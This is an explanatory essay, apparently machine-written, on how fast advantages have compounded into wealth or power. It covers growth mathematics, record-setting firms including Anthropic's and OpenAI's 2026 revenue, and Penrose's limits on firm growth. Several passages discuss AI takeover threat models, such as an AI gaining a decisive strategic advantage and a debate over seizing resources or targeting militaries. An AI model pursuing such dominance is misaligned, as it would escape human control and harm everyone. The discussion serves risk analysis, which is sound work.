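# How fast a single advantage has ever grown into wealth and power, and what limited it

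## What it means to compound an edge, and how to measure its speed

An edge is a single ability or asset that gives an actor a clear advantage over its rivals, such as better trading forecasts or a better product. An edge compounds when the gains from it are reinvested and produce further gains. For example, a trader with good forecasts makes a profit, trades a larger sum the next year, and makes a larger profit. People, firms, gangs and armies have all grown this way, at very different speeds.

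It also bears on artificial intelligence. Some arguments about AI risk assume that a system with one strong ability could earn money with it, spend the money on more ability (more computers, for instance), and reach a dominant position before anybody could respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a position a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes a definition of the term as a lead large enough for the system to achieve "complete world domination". How large a lead that takes depends on the rivals. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder to reach than the power to destroy.

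Speed matters because leads tend to erode. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which models AI competition between a leader and a follower, separates two cases: rivals invest and imitate until the gap closes, or the leader's gains produce further gains and the gap widens. An essay on that study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that commanding technological leads have always eroded in the past, citing Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors. Two examples are weak evidence for "always", but they do show the risk of compounding slowly, which gives rivals more time to copy the leader.

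### Doubling time

The simplest kind of compounding is exponential growth. If size x grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = g·x, then x(t) = x₀·e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting size and g the growth rate. Size doubles when e^(gT) = 2, so the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

With continuous compounding, a quantity growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one growing at 69% a year doubles in about one. Doubling time is convenient for comparing very different cases because it works for dollars, soldiers and square miles alike.

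Growing from $1 million to $1 trillion means growing by a factor of a million, which takes about 20 doublings, since 2 to the 20th power is 1,048,576. At one doubling a year, this takes 20 years. At one every four months, it takes 80 months, or just under seven years. These times are not forecasts, because they assume the growth rate holds through all 20 doublings, and hardly anything keeps its growth rate that long.

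People who study AI apply the same unit to the whole world economy. Bostrom sorted possible AI "takeoffs" by length into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more precise test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, applies a general form of that test to estimates of past world output and finds only two apparent speed-ups sharp enough to fail it. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The other case is earlier and less certain, and falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The test doesn't work for a single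 firm, because a firm starts from almost nothing and its first few doublings may take days.

### Growth that slows with size

A more general equation lets the growth rate depend on size:

dx/dt = a·x^b

Here the growth rate is a·x^(b−1). With b = 1 it is constant and growth is exponential. With b below 1 there are diminishing returns: the growth rate falls as size rises, and in the long run x grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1−b)), which is slower than any exponential. With b above 1 each doubling is shorter than the last, and the formula gives an infinite size at a finite date. (In practice something outside the formula stops it first.)

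*Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) measures b for companies, using the accounts of 31,553 companies on US markets from 1950 to 2018 and 3,160 on Chinese markets from 1996 to 2020. It starts from the bookkeeping identity that a firm's assets grow by its net income plus its new borrowing. Across the US firms, net income rises with assets to the power of about 0.85, so a firm with ten times the assets earns only about seven times as much. Debt is a roughly constant share of assets, about half. Borrowing at that level doubles a, and therefore the growth rate, but leaves b at 0.85. For Chinese firms the income exponent is 0.83, but debts grow somewhat faster than assets and the growth curve has a different shape.

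An exponent of b = 0.85 gives nearly the same growth as an exponent of 1 over one or two doublings, but much slower growth over twenty. Each doubling takes 2^(1−b) times as long as the one before, which is 11% longer at b = 0.85, and these delays compound. The table applies this formula to growth from $1 million to $1 trillion. It includes b = 1.15 only for contrast; nobody measured that value.

| b | Total time if the first doubling takes a year | Total time if the first doubling takes four months | Length of the last doubling, if the first takes a year |
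|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 64 years | about 21 years | about 7 years |
| 1 | 20 years | under 7 years | 1 year |
| 1.15 | about 9 years | about 3 years | under 2 months |

The 0.85 is an average, so it doesn't describe the fastest cases. Apple grew well above the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted, although its path still looked more like a power of time than an exponential. Their data also begin when a firm lists its shares, so they miss the fast growth before that. Small errors in b change the result considerably, since 0.8 gives growth as t^5 and 0.9 gives t^10. The cause of the exponent is unsettled. Zhang and colleagues suggest the internal structure of firms or the pressure that market size puts on large firms, but don't decide between them. The cause matters when applying the figure to other kinds of organization, because an exponent that comes from human organization need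 not hold for an organization made of software, while one that comes from market size probably would.

The dispute over AI can be put in terms of b. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) asked why an abrupt explosion of intelligence should be plausible when invested money, which also produces more of itself, is expected to grow at a steady exponential rate. That is close to asking why b should be above 1 for an AI that works on improving AI. One reader replied that improving one's own mind would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth looks steady from inside but is explosive by premodern standards. The reply shows that growth regimes can change, but it gives no value for b.

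### The binding limit

The equation treats an actor as a single unit, but real growth needs several inputs at once, and one often can't replace another. A bus company with 50 buses and 20 drivers can run only 20 buses. It could run another by hiring one more driver, but not by buying more buses. Drivers are the binding limit, which is the limit that sets the growth rate at a given moment, so easing any other changes nothing. If the company hires more than 30 new drivers, buses become the binding limit.

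Most inputs are a little more flexible than buses and drivers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of automation and economic growth, write total output Y as a combination of the outputs Yᵢ of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, output cannot exceed that of the scarcest task, even if every other task is infinite. With two tasks and a σ of 0.5, the formula is Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks are at 10, output is 5. Raising the first task a thousandfold, to 10,000, lifts output to 9.99, and raising it to infinity lifts output to 10. An unlimited edge in one of these two tasks therefore yields only one of the twenty doublings in the example above. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Young of around 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution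 between capital and labor, so 0.5 is not an extreme choice.

Over time, the slowest-growing task limits the growth of total output. If one task doubles every year and the other grows by 5% a year, total output soon grows by little more than 5%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies this to AI and concludes that economic growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of these slow tasks, or weak links. Jones adds that if a chain fails when one link fails, an AI that is superhuman at a single task, such as software engineering, could do great damage in the wrong hands long before it could make anybody enormously rich.

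How hard a limit binds depends on σ, which depends on how much time people have to find a way around the limit. A company short of drivers can raise wages, train mechanics to drive, or buy a competitor with spare drivers. The fixed formula leaves out this search for workarounds, which a capable actor would presumably be good at.

### What grows, and by which route

"It grew tenfold in a year" can refer to revenue, to wealth, or to control over people and territory, and these grow at different speeds. Revenue is a flow, which a firm can raise only by delivering more to customers or charging them more. Wealth is a stock, and most large fortunes consist of shares valued at the latest market price. That price depends on what buyers expect, so wealth can double in a week while revenue stays flat. Much of it is paper wealth, meaning that the owner could not sell most of it at the market price.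 Revenue can also grow quickly while a firm loses money. ABC News reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, alongside a large net loss.

Control requires that other people obey, or cannot resist. Very rich people can lack it, and it can change hands abruptly, as when Cortés and Pizarro, with a few hundred Spaniards each and many local allies, brought down empires. Whether an advantage leads to control also depends on who holds the advantage. One member of Grace's reading group proposed America's first atomic bombs as a case of decisive strategic advantage. Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world that way, but noted that the country was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group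 inside the bomb project would have found it hard to do the same.

An actor can get bigger by building, buying or seizing. Building, or organic growth, means expanding one's own operations, and it runs into one binding limit after another. Buying avoids some of these limits. A firm that buys another of equal size doubles in a day, but the combined size of the two firms hasn't changed, and the doubling is evidence of access to money more than of an edge in production. Seizing doesn't require a willing seller, but it does require the strength to overcome the owner and anyone who comes to the owner's aid.

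Grace's reading group debated how much faster a team could gain power by seizing resources. It started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, about thirteen doublings, to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant, Diego Caleiro, objected that instead of outproducing everybody, the team could target a small part of the world that matters most, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a dominant firm is more likely to lose its assets to force than to get away with taking other people's. Christiano did allow that a company could make a similar gain without building, buying or seizing anything. If AI research suddenly became the resource that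 counted, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of them by value, which is also about thirteen doublings. Christiano thought such a jump unlikely, and it would have to take most of the world by surprise.

### How records mislead

Any list of the fastest growth on record includes only winners, so it is subject to survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from learning from successes alone. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes Jerker Denrell's work on this problem. Denrell heard a speaker praise serial entrepreneurs for their persistence and for winning support from skeptics, and reflected that a person needs the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly. Companies that fail close down and drop out of the data, so risk looks like a cause of success.

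Looking only at the most successful cases can turn up a record with no edge behind it. If 1,024 people each stake everything they have on a fair coin once a year, double or nothing, then after ten years one of them, on average, will have 1,024 times the starting sum. That person's history will look exactly like ten years of compounding. *A normative theory of luck* summarizes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu that goes further. In the model, the most extreme successes tend to come from settings with strong reinforcement, where early luck can overwhelm merit, so exceptional success can even be a sign of lower merit. Fast compounding is a setting of that kind. The fastest case did happen, so the top speed stands, but selection biases both the explanation of that case and the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a large group of comparable cases. Calculating a base rate requires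 counting the other 1,023 people as well.

Small starting sizes also make percentage growth misleading, since a firm with one customer doubles when it finds a second. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, smaller and younger firms grow faster on average, and their growth fluctuates more. *Scaling behavior in economics* reports that the spread of yearly growth rates follows a power law in company size. A ranking by percentage growth therefore ends up with many tiny firms that had one very good year. Timing the growth between two fixed sizes, say from $1 billion to $10 billion, gives a fairer comparison.

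Finally, any record may be broken. If cases arrive one after another under unchanging conditions, each of the first n is equally likely to be the largest, so the nth sets a new record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records among N cases is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which *Extremes and Records* (2019) gives as roughly ln N plus a constant of about 0.58. This total keeps rising without limit as cases accumulate, but slowly. For 1,000 cases it is about seven, a figure *Approximately Optimal Spatial Design* (2020) also gives. By the same reasoning, a record that has stood through 1,000 cases has an even chance of falling during the next 1,000. A new kind of actor, with different binding limits, would change those odds, and the old cases would then be a much weaker guide to how soon the record might fall or by how much.

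## The fastest-growing firms

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, a 39-fold increase, or 108% a year for five years. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), investment researchers at Morgan Stanley, compared this forecast with the growth of US public companies with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion (in 2024 dollars) over five-year periods between 1950 and 2024. Across 18,897 such periods, growth averaged 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, and no company reached 108%.

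OpenAI was already ahead of that path, with about $13 billion of revenue expected for 2025, so Mauboussin and Callahan repeated the test from that figure. OpenAI would have to grow 72.7% a year to reach the $200 billion it projected for 2030. In more than 16,400 periods, no company starting at $6.5 billion or more had grown that fast either. Oracle had forecast that its cloud division would grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. Companies with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion grew by an average of 5.7% a year.

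### How much a count of zero proves

If an event has never happened in N independent tries, one common rule puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/N, and another, due to Laplace, estimates the probability at 1/(N+2). With N = 18,897, these give 0.016% and 0.005%. But the 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, so many of them must overlap and are not independent. If N is closer to 2,229, the first rule gives 0.13%, which is about eight times as high but still low. The sample also excludes private companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic both were when Mauboussin and Callahan wrote, and anything before 1950, such as the rise of Standard Oil.

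Mauboussin and Callahan also express the forecast in standard deviations. OpenAI's 108% is 101 points above the average, or about 9.5 standard deviations. Growth rates don't follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, under which the chance of such growth would be around 1 in 10²¹. Mauboussin and Callahan explain in a note that real growth rates bunch more tightly around the average and also have fatter tails, which means extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. About one company in a thousand grew at 55% to 60% a year, while the bell curve predicts about three in a million. The bell curve is therefore wrong by a factor of several hundred at around five standard deviations, and presumably by much more at 9.5, so the count of zero is better evidence than the number of standard deviations.

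### Why large firms vary less

The spread of growth rates narrows as firms get larger, partly because of averaging. A large firm has many products, regions and customers, so a boom in one makes less difference to the whole. If a firm consisted of n equal and independent parts, the spread of its growth would shrink by a factor of the square root of n. Companies with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion are about three times as large as those with $2 billion to $5 billion, so by that rule the standard deviation of their growth should be around 6 points, but it is 9.6. The parts of a real firm evidently rise and fall largely together, since they share managers, a brand and an economy. A firm that gets nearly all its revenue from one technology, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, should gain even less from averaging, and its growth should stay as erratic as that of a much smaller firm, in both directions.

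Market share also limits how much a firm can grow. A firm with 1% of its market can double six times before it has most of the market, but a firm with 60% can't double unless the market grows.

*The Base Rate Book*, which Mauboussin and Callahan published with Darius Majd at Credit Suisse in 2016, sorts firms by starting sales and follows them for up to ten years. There too, the spread of growth rates narrows with size, and it also narrows over longer periods because a firm's good and bad years partly cancel. The research group Epoch AI could find only seven US companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years, according to The Decoder. Doing so in ten years takes growth of 26% a year. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, or 39% a year, while Google took ten years.

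### Four earlier sprints

Google's revenue grew much faster when the company was small. Its filings show revenue of $440 million in 2002, $1.47 billion in 2003, $3.19 billion in 2004 and $6.14 billion in 2005. The doubling time lengthened from about 7 months to 11 and then 13. A very successful firm usually adds more revenue each year than it did the year before, even as its percentage growth falls.

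Zoom, the video-call company, had a faster burst of growth when the pandemic closed offices in 2020. Its revenue was $188 million in the quarter that ended in January, $328 million in the next and $664 million in the one after that. In the following quarter growth slowed to 17%, a rate that would double revenue in about 13 months. By the summer most people who needed video calls presumably had them. In the year to January 2023 Zoom's revenue grew by 7%.

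Moderna grew even faster. It had one major product, a Covid vaccine, which governments had ordered in advance. Quarterly revenue rose nearly thirteenfold in a year, from $571 million at the end of 2020 to $7.2 billion at the end of 2021. Demand then fell, and annual revenue dropped from $19.3 billion in 2022 to $6.8 billion in 2023 and $3.2 billion in 2024.

Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, had much larger sales than any other company here when its rapid growth began. Its sales rose from $7.2 billion in one quarter of 2023 to $13.5 billion in the next, and from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $130 billion two years later.

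Zoom and Moderna doubled quickly, but they are poor examples of compounding. Each grew because it had a good product ready when demand suddenly appeared, not because it reinvested profits, and growth stopped when the demand was met. A short doubling time therefore doesn't by itself show that an advantage is compounding.

### Anthropic's recognized revenue

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, had to publish its accounts in the fall of 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated October 26, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter on November 2. The figures are for revenue recognized under standard accounting rules, though the interim statements are unaudited. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16,286 million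 for the first half of 2026, including $11,555 million in the second quarter, which leaves $4,731 million for the first. Third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, up from $1,382 million a year earlier.

If revenue grows from R₁ in one quarter to R₂ in the next, its doubling time in months is 3 × ln 2 / ln(R₂/R₁). The doubling time was 2.3 months from the first quarter to the second and 5.4 months from the second to the third. The table compares this growth with the earlier sprints and gives the doubling time in the period after each one.

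| Company | Periods compared | Revenue before and after | Doubling time | Doubling time in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2002 and 2003 (full years) | $0.44 billion to $1.47 billion | 6.9 months | 10.7 months |
| Zoom | Quarters to April and July 2020 | $0.33 billion to $0.66 billion | 3.0 months | 13 months |
| Moderna | Last quarter of 2020, first of 2021 | $0.57 billion to $1.94 billion | 1.7 months | 2.6 months |
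| Nvidia | Quarters to April and July 2023 | $7.2 billion to $13.5 billion | 3.3 months | 7.1 months |
| Anthropic | First and second quarters of 2026 | $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion | 2.3 months | 5.4 months |

Every company in the table slowed in the next period. This is partly a selection effect, because the companies were chosen for very fast growth, and a very fast quarter is usually followed by a slower one.

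Anthropic's growth looks steadier over a longer period. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment adviser's newsletter, starts with the prospectus figure of $197 million in revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue had risen 86-fold to $16,956 million. That is 6.4 doublings in 21 months, or one every 3.3 months on average. The doubling time hardly varied, at 3.2 months up to the third quarter of 2025, 3.4 months over the next two quarters and 3.3 months over the two after that. The slow third quarter of 2026 therefore mostly offset an unusually fast second quarter, and recognized revenue up to September shows little sign of a lasting slowdown.

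Over the last of those years, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about twelvefold, from $5.5 billion. Google took three years to grow fourteenfold, and ended with about as much revenue as Anthropic had at the start. Only Moderna had a comparable year, and it started with less than half of Anthropic's starting revenue.

Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning they were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. That is 11% of the $5.4 billion increase in revenue over the same period, too little to explain the slowdown, although the price cuts may be an early effect of competition.

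### Run-rates, and how the two companies count

Only run-rates are available for the period after September. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. One good month therefore raises the whole figure, and holidays can also shift it. The figure can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds in breach of its rules, and no outsider has verified it. Ehsan also calculates that third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, a little below the run-rate of about $71 billion at the end of September. This gap is expected for a growing firm, since a quarter's revenue reflects the middle of the quarter and a run-rate reflects the end.

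Anthropic's most recent run-rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. An increase of 14% in a month would double revenue in 5.3 months, about the same as in the third quarter. *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, in the Free Press Journal, gives earlier run-rates of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion at the end of July. These figures imply a doubling time of around two months in the first part of the year and more than nine months from July to October, even with the strong October. This is a much sharper slowdown than the quarterly accounts show. But the July figure is from a press report, and a 28-day window in late summer may not be typical.

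When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only the share it receives, as You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI's most important number*. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic books $100 and OpenAI books $80. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is. It doesn't affect growth rates if the proportion of sales through cloud platforms stays the same, but if that proportion is rising, Anthropic's growth looks somewhat faster than it is.

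By You and Bye's figures, OpenAI's run-rate tripled in a year, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion, doubling about every seven and a half months. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that growth then stalled, with the run-rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about where it had been two months earlier. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. People inside the company blame the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and customers who did not increase their spending. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, GPT-6, released in September, about two months before GPT-6.2, had sold well, and OpenAI had expected a run-rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

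### A spurt or a break with the past

You and Bye of Epoch AI offer two readings of these numbers. The first is that growth sped up only temporarily in 2026. Around the end of 2025, AI models became good enough at programming to work as coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, and customers rushed to buy them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went on general sale in May 2025. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's run-rate had passed $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year.

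OpenAI's growth had surged and then slowed before. The company earned about $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. In 2023 it reached a run-rate of $1 billion, and in 2024 growth slowed to a factor of three. On this view, revenue follows a series of S-curves, each with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. A new ability starts a new curve, and total growth continues only if the next curve starts before the last one flattens. OpenAI's autumn slowdown looks like a gap between two curves.

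The other reading is that AI companies no longer follow the base rate. You and Bye combine the two companies so that customers switching between them don't affect the result. Combined run-rate revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Annualized growth was therefore 3.1-fold, then 4.7-fold, then 7.5-fold. Growth sped up as the companies got larger, the opposite of what Mauboussin and Callahan find for firms in general. In the equation dx/dt = a·x^b, these figures correspond to a b of about 1.2, compared with the 0.85 that Zhang and colleagues measured for public companies, though three growth rates are very few for estimating an exponent. A b above 1 would result if revenue bought computing power, computing power made better models, and better models brought in more revenue, a loop that You and Bye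 also describe. It would also result if a big new S-curve happened to start in late 2025.

The figures since August support the first reading. Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to about $131 billion, up from $105 billion some three months earlier. That is growth of roughly 2.4-fold a year, slower than in any of the three earlier periods, and it largely removes the case for a b above 1. You and Bye had already noticed a milder slowdown. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

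One slow season is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, however, because an apparent slowdown at Anthropic in 2025 was soon followed by much faster growth. An undated analysis by Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's run-rate was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. It also found signs that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year from July 2025, as a curve with that break fitted the data moderately better than one without. Anthropic's run-rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

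The range of forecasts for Anthropic is correspondingly wide. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in late October that next year's revenue would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and $193 billion or more at any of the growth rates it had measured from the prospectus. The run-rate reached $81 billion two days after Cape Fear published these figures, so the lower forecast would now mean almost no further growth. Ehsan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

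If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, a calculation that You and Bye call very naive. Either growth will slow well before then or AI will transform the whole economy, and each additional year of tripling makes the transformation more likely.

### What the 2026 results did to the base-rate argument

The base rate was a poor guide to 2026, and Anthropic's own forecast was only a little better. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic expected growth of fourfold or less for the year and that OpenAI budgeted for about 2.2-fold. Anthropic's run-rate rose ninefold in ten months. OpenAI's rose from about $21 billion to $50 billion, or 2.4-fold, which was close to its budget even after the stall.

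No company in the historical sample that started with revenue of $6.5 billion or more grew by 72.7% a year for five years, which would have multiplied its revenue by 15.4. Anthropic may become the first, though its five years aren't over. It started 2026 with a run-rate of $9 billion and has already multiplied that by nine, so it needs to grow by about 14% a year from here to reach 15.4 times by the end of 2030. The comparison is rough because the historical sample uses full-year sales. Anthropic may also beat the seven years that Tesla and Meta took to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion. Measured by run-rate, it has covered about nine-tenths of that distance, on a logarithmic scale, in less than a year.

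OpenAI's forecast of $145 billion for 2029 also looks less outlandish. Reaching it through steady growth of 108% a year from 2024 would have meant revenue of $16 billion in 2026 and $33 billion in 2027. With revenue now running at $50 billion a year, OpenAI is more than a year ahead of that path and could reach the target by growing about 50% a year. That would still be extraordinary growth for a company of this size, and its revenue has not grown for the past two months.

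Mauboussin and Callahan recommended using the base rate as a first guess and revising it as results came in. They saw reason to revise it upward because ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and OpenAI's revenue had grown about 250% in 2025. The results of 2026 justify a much larger revision to the chance that an AI company can grow tenfold in a year from several billion dollars, and a smaller one to the chance that it can do so twice in a row. Zoom and Moderna also had spectacular years, and a single fast year is roughly what we would expect under either reading. Only the growth that follows can show which is right, and so far there are only a few months of it, mostly slow.

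Anthropic and OpenAI are also a selected sample, the two winners in a crowded field. According to You and Bye, every other company devoted to building AI models, including Mistral and the Chinese labs, had a revenue run-rate below $1 billion when last reported, in late 2025 or 2026. Most of these firms had similar technology and many of the same potential customers. Growth at Anthropic's speed is the exception even among companies with strong AI models, and companies somewhat behind the best model seem to miss out on most of the revenue.

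Anthropic set the new record for how fast an edge has grown, going from under $1 billion a year to nearly $70 billion in 21 months, a doubling time of about 3.3 months. At that pace, the 20 doublings from $1 million to $1 trillion would take five and a half years. Anthropic has sustained it for 6.4 doublings and relied on outside investors for much of the money.

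## Hiring, managers and coordination as limits on growth

A firm whose revenue doubles every few months has to add people at a similar pace or get much more out of the people it has. Hiring that fast is hard even for a firm with unlimited money, as the economist Edith Penrose argued in her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. Even experienced managers have no experience of that particular firm when they join. *Edith Penrose* (Langlois, 2024) traces her ideas to the summer of 1954, which she spent inside the Hercules Powder Company, a large American chemicals maker.

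### Penrose's argument

Somebody has to plan each expansion, and managers who know the firm have to oversee it. Penrose held that such managers must "at least know and approve" the firm's plans (quoted in Tan and Mahoney, 2007, *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*). Much of their knowledge is about how they work together, such as who can decide what, whose estimates run high, and how the firm really handles a late order. No manual covers all of this, so newcomers learn it by working alongside people who already know it, and teaching them leaves those people less time for other work.

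This puts a ceiling on the speed of growth. Let s be the share of experienced managers' time left over after they have run the existing business, and h the years of their time it takes to train one newcomer. The number of experienced managers can then grow at a rate of at most

g = s/h

If the existing business takes 80% of managers' time and each newcomer takes half a year of a manager's time, g is 0.2/0.5, or 40% a year, a doubling time of about 21 months. This ceiling stays the same as the firm grows, provided s and h don't change. Penrose's argument therefore implies a limit on how fast a firm can grow, but not on how large it can become.

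A firm can exceed the limit on its growth for a while by hiring people faster than it can train them, or by moving managers from training to new projects. It then starts the next period short of managers who know the firm, and growth slows. Economists call this the Penrose effect. But growth also creates spare capacity later, according to Mahoney's lecture slides, *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)* (2009). Once a project becomes routine, it takes up less of its managers' time, and the firm looks for something new for them to do.

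The ceiling applies to growth in the number of managers, so revenue can rise faster. A software company can serve ten times as many customers without ten times as many managers, and Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips. Franchising is an older way to avoid the limit, since each franchisee manages an outlet and the chain has fewer managers to train. Tan and Mahoney cite two 1990s studies, by Thompson and by Shane, in which US firms that franchised grew faster than those that ran their own outlets.

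### Do fast-growing firms slow down afterwards?

A convincing test of whether a shortage of managers limits growth has to show that, after a period of fast growth, growth slows more where experienced managers are scarcer. The slowdown alone is not enough evidence, because luck can produce the same pattern.

Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, studied Japanese firms that had entered US industries. Rapid growth in one period reduced growth in the next in industries with high unionization, globalization and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down). These industries plausibly need the most from managers. An earlier version, Tan and Mahoney (2003), also reported that the firms in general did not sustain high employment growth for two periods in a row, but luck alone could explain that.

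Their 2007 study measured the supply of managers more directly. It covers 118 US investments by 92 Japanese firms and compares employment growth between the first and fourth years after entry with growth between the fourth and seventh. Average growth fell from 186% to 47%. Yet the firms that grew fastest at first also tended to grow slightly faster later (a correlation of 0.17), so the sample as a whole shows no sign of a Penrose effect.

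Fast early growth was followed by slower growth only in some conditions. Japanese firms often sent expatriates from headquarters, who knew the firm and could train local recruits. Tan and Mahoney estimate that an extra 100 percentage points of early growth was associated with about 3 points less growth later at operations that started with no expatriates, but about 13 points more where expatriates made up about a quarter of the staff. Growth was also harder to sustain in unpredictable markets, where managers presumably had more to work out for themselves and less time to train others. These results fit Penrose's mechanism, but the sample is small and so is the 3-point loss.

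Two much larger studies measured the effect across whole economies. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011) followed 11,525 Swedish firms. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 144,705 Dutch firms. (The Dutch study's abstract gives 128,368, but its results use the larger sample.) Both studies measure a firm's size by its number of employees, and separate the people it hired from those it gained by buying other firms.

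| | Sweden, 1987–1996 | Netherlands, 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 11,525 | 144,705 |
| Average observations per firm | about 9 | about 4.2 |
| Effect of last year's organic growth on this year's | −0.096 | −0.440 |
| Effect of last year's acquisitions on this year's organic growth | +0.092 | −0.013 |

The Dutch figure of −0.440 means that if a firm's organic growth was 10 points higher than usual one year, it was about 4.4 points lower the next. When the calculation includes four years of past growth, the effect fades from −0.466 after one year to −0.051 after four. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues conclude that the Penrose effect is robust across countries and decades.

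Part of the effect is probably an artifact. The Dutch estimates, and apparently the Swedish ones, compare each year's growth with the same firm's average over a few years. One very good year raises that average, which makes the firm's other years look weak even if growth is pure luck. Economists call this Nickell bias. In the simplest version of the calculation, random growth over T years gives an effect of −1/T. That is −0.11 with nine observations per firm, slightly larger than the whole Swedish effect, and −0.24 with 4.2 observations, more than half of the Dutch one. A rough correction leaves an effect of perhaps −0.2 to −0.3 in the Netherlands and close to zero in Sweden, though the other variables in the real calculations could change both figures.

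The bias would also explain most of the difference between small Dutch firms (−0.498) and large ones (−0.299), because each small firm has about half as many observations as each large one.

*Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007), an earlier paper on the Swedish data, used a method that avoids this problem. Across 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade, the effect of past growth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It became significant only when the analysis was limited to years in which a firm was growing, and selecting years by their outcome can introduce its own biases.

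Even a real slowdown may have causes other than a shortage of managers. Lockett and colleagues think that growing firms use up the easiest opportunities first and then have to look further afield. They also cite the economist Paul Geroski, who doubted that absorbing new people noticeably slows growth. The large samples therefore give Penrose only modest support. Better evidence for her mechanism comes from studies of what managers do during an expansion.

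### What goes wrong inside a firm

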